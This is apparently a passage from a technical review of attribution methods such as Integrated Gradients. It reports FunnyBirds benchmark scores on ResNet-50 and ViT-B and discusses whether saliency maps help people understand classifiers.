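FunnyBirds is a set of synthetic images of birds assembled from labelled parts. A tester can remove a part and see how the classifier responds, without leaving a grey hole in the image. Myana and colleagues ran the FunnyBirds tests on three networks. For each part, they summed the attributions inside its outline, widened slightly to include the edges, and counted the part as important if the sum exceeded a certain share of the map's total.

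The tests fall into three groups:

- Completeness (unrelated to the property that attributions sum to the change in score) asks whether the important parts are enough to identify the bird, whether removing them changes the prediction, and whether the map avoids parts that the network ignores.
- Correctness removes each part alone and compares the drops in the logit with the parts' attributions. The rank correlation is rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.
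- Contrastivity picks two other classes that each share different parts with the bird, and checks whether the map for each class favours the parts belonging to it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | ResNet-50, completeness | ResNet-50, correctness | ResNet-50, contrastivity | ViT-B, completeness | ViT-B, correctness | ViT-B, contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.862 | 0.590 | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.650 | 0.910 |
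| IDGI | 0.861 | 0.615 | 0.958 | 0.900 | 0.664 | 0.918 |
| ERIG | 0.907 | 0.608 | 0.985 | 0.929 | 0.766 | 0.948 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.810 | 0.545 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.780 | 0.856 |
| Guided IG | 0.749 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| Blur IG | 0.711 | 0.440 | 0.491 | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.533 |

IG does well, especially on contrastivity. Its maps clearly change with the class being explained, which is more encouraging than the visual impression from the randomisation checks. ERIG does slightly better overall, but its lead over the strongest competitor averages 3.4% on completeness and 2.1% on contrastivity, far less than its lead on stability.

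Correctness is the most revealing test because it uses the network's own response to each part. IG's 0.590 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. Guided IG and Blur IG scored below 0.5, which means they ranked the parts slightly worse than chance. Blur IG's contrastivity is also close to chance on both networks. Guided IG and Blur IG did poorly in the same team's photograph tests too, but Kim and colleagues found them better than IG, so an unusual implementation or setting could explain the poor results in both sets of tests.

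Even here, the known answer partly describes the data. The designers know which parts are enough to identify a species, but a network may rely on just one of them. A map that highlights only that part would be right about the network but lose points for missing the others. Planted shortcuts have a similar weakness unless the tester confirms that the network uses them. In the digit experiment, removing the bright corner patch confirmed that the network used it.

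Even when the whole function is written out, the right attribution still depends on whether the user asks about small changes at the target or about the whole path. Akhtar and Jalwana give an example in which the score is x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 when both inputs are at most 1, and 4x₁ + x₂ + 2 when both are above 1. They call IG's result at the target (1.5, 1.5) counterintuitive because it gives more credit to x₂, although x₁ has the larger weight there. (They print attributions of 3.5 and 6.5, but IG's formula gives 3 and 4.5.) But x₂ has the larger weight for the first two-thirds of the path from zero.

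### Do maps help people?

The label-shuffling check suggests that someone debugging a network could see the digit in the IG map, conclude that the network "looks at the digit", and approve a network that can only guess. Any study of IG with human participants should therefore include an edge detector as a placebo. If people do as well with its outlines, which don't depend on the network, the IG map hasn't helped them understand the network.

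Maps have helped in some cases. With the chest X-rays, a map prompted the suspicion about the printed characters, which an experiment then tested.

Predicting a classifier's behaviour from a map seems harder. In the user study described in the discussion of masks, single maps from I-GOS didn't help people significantly, although I-GOS does very well on insertion and deletion. A good score on those tests therefore doesn't mean that people can use the map to predict how the classifier will respond to a partly covered photograph.
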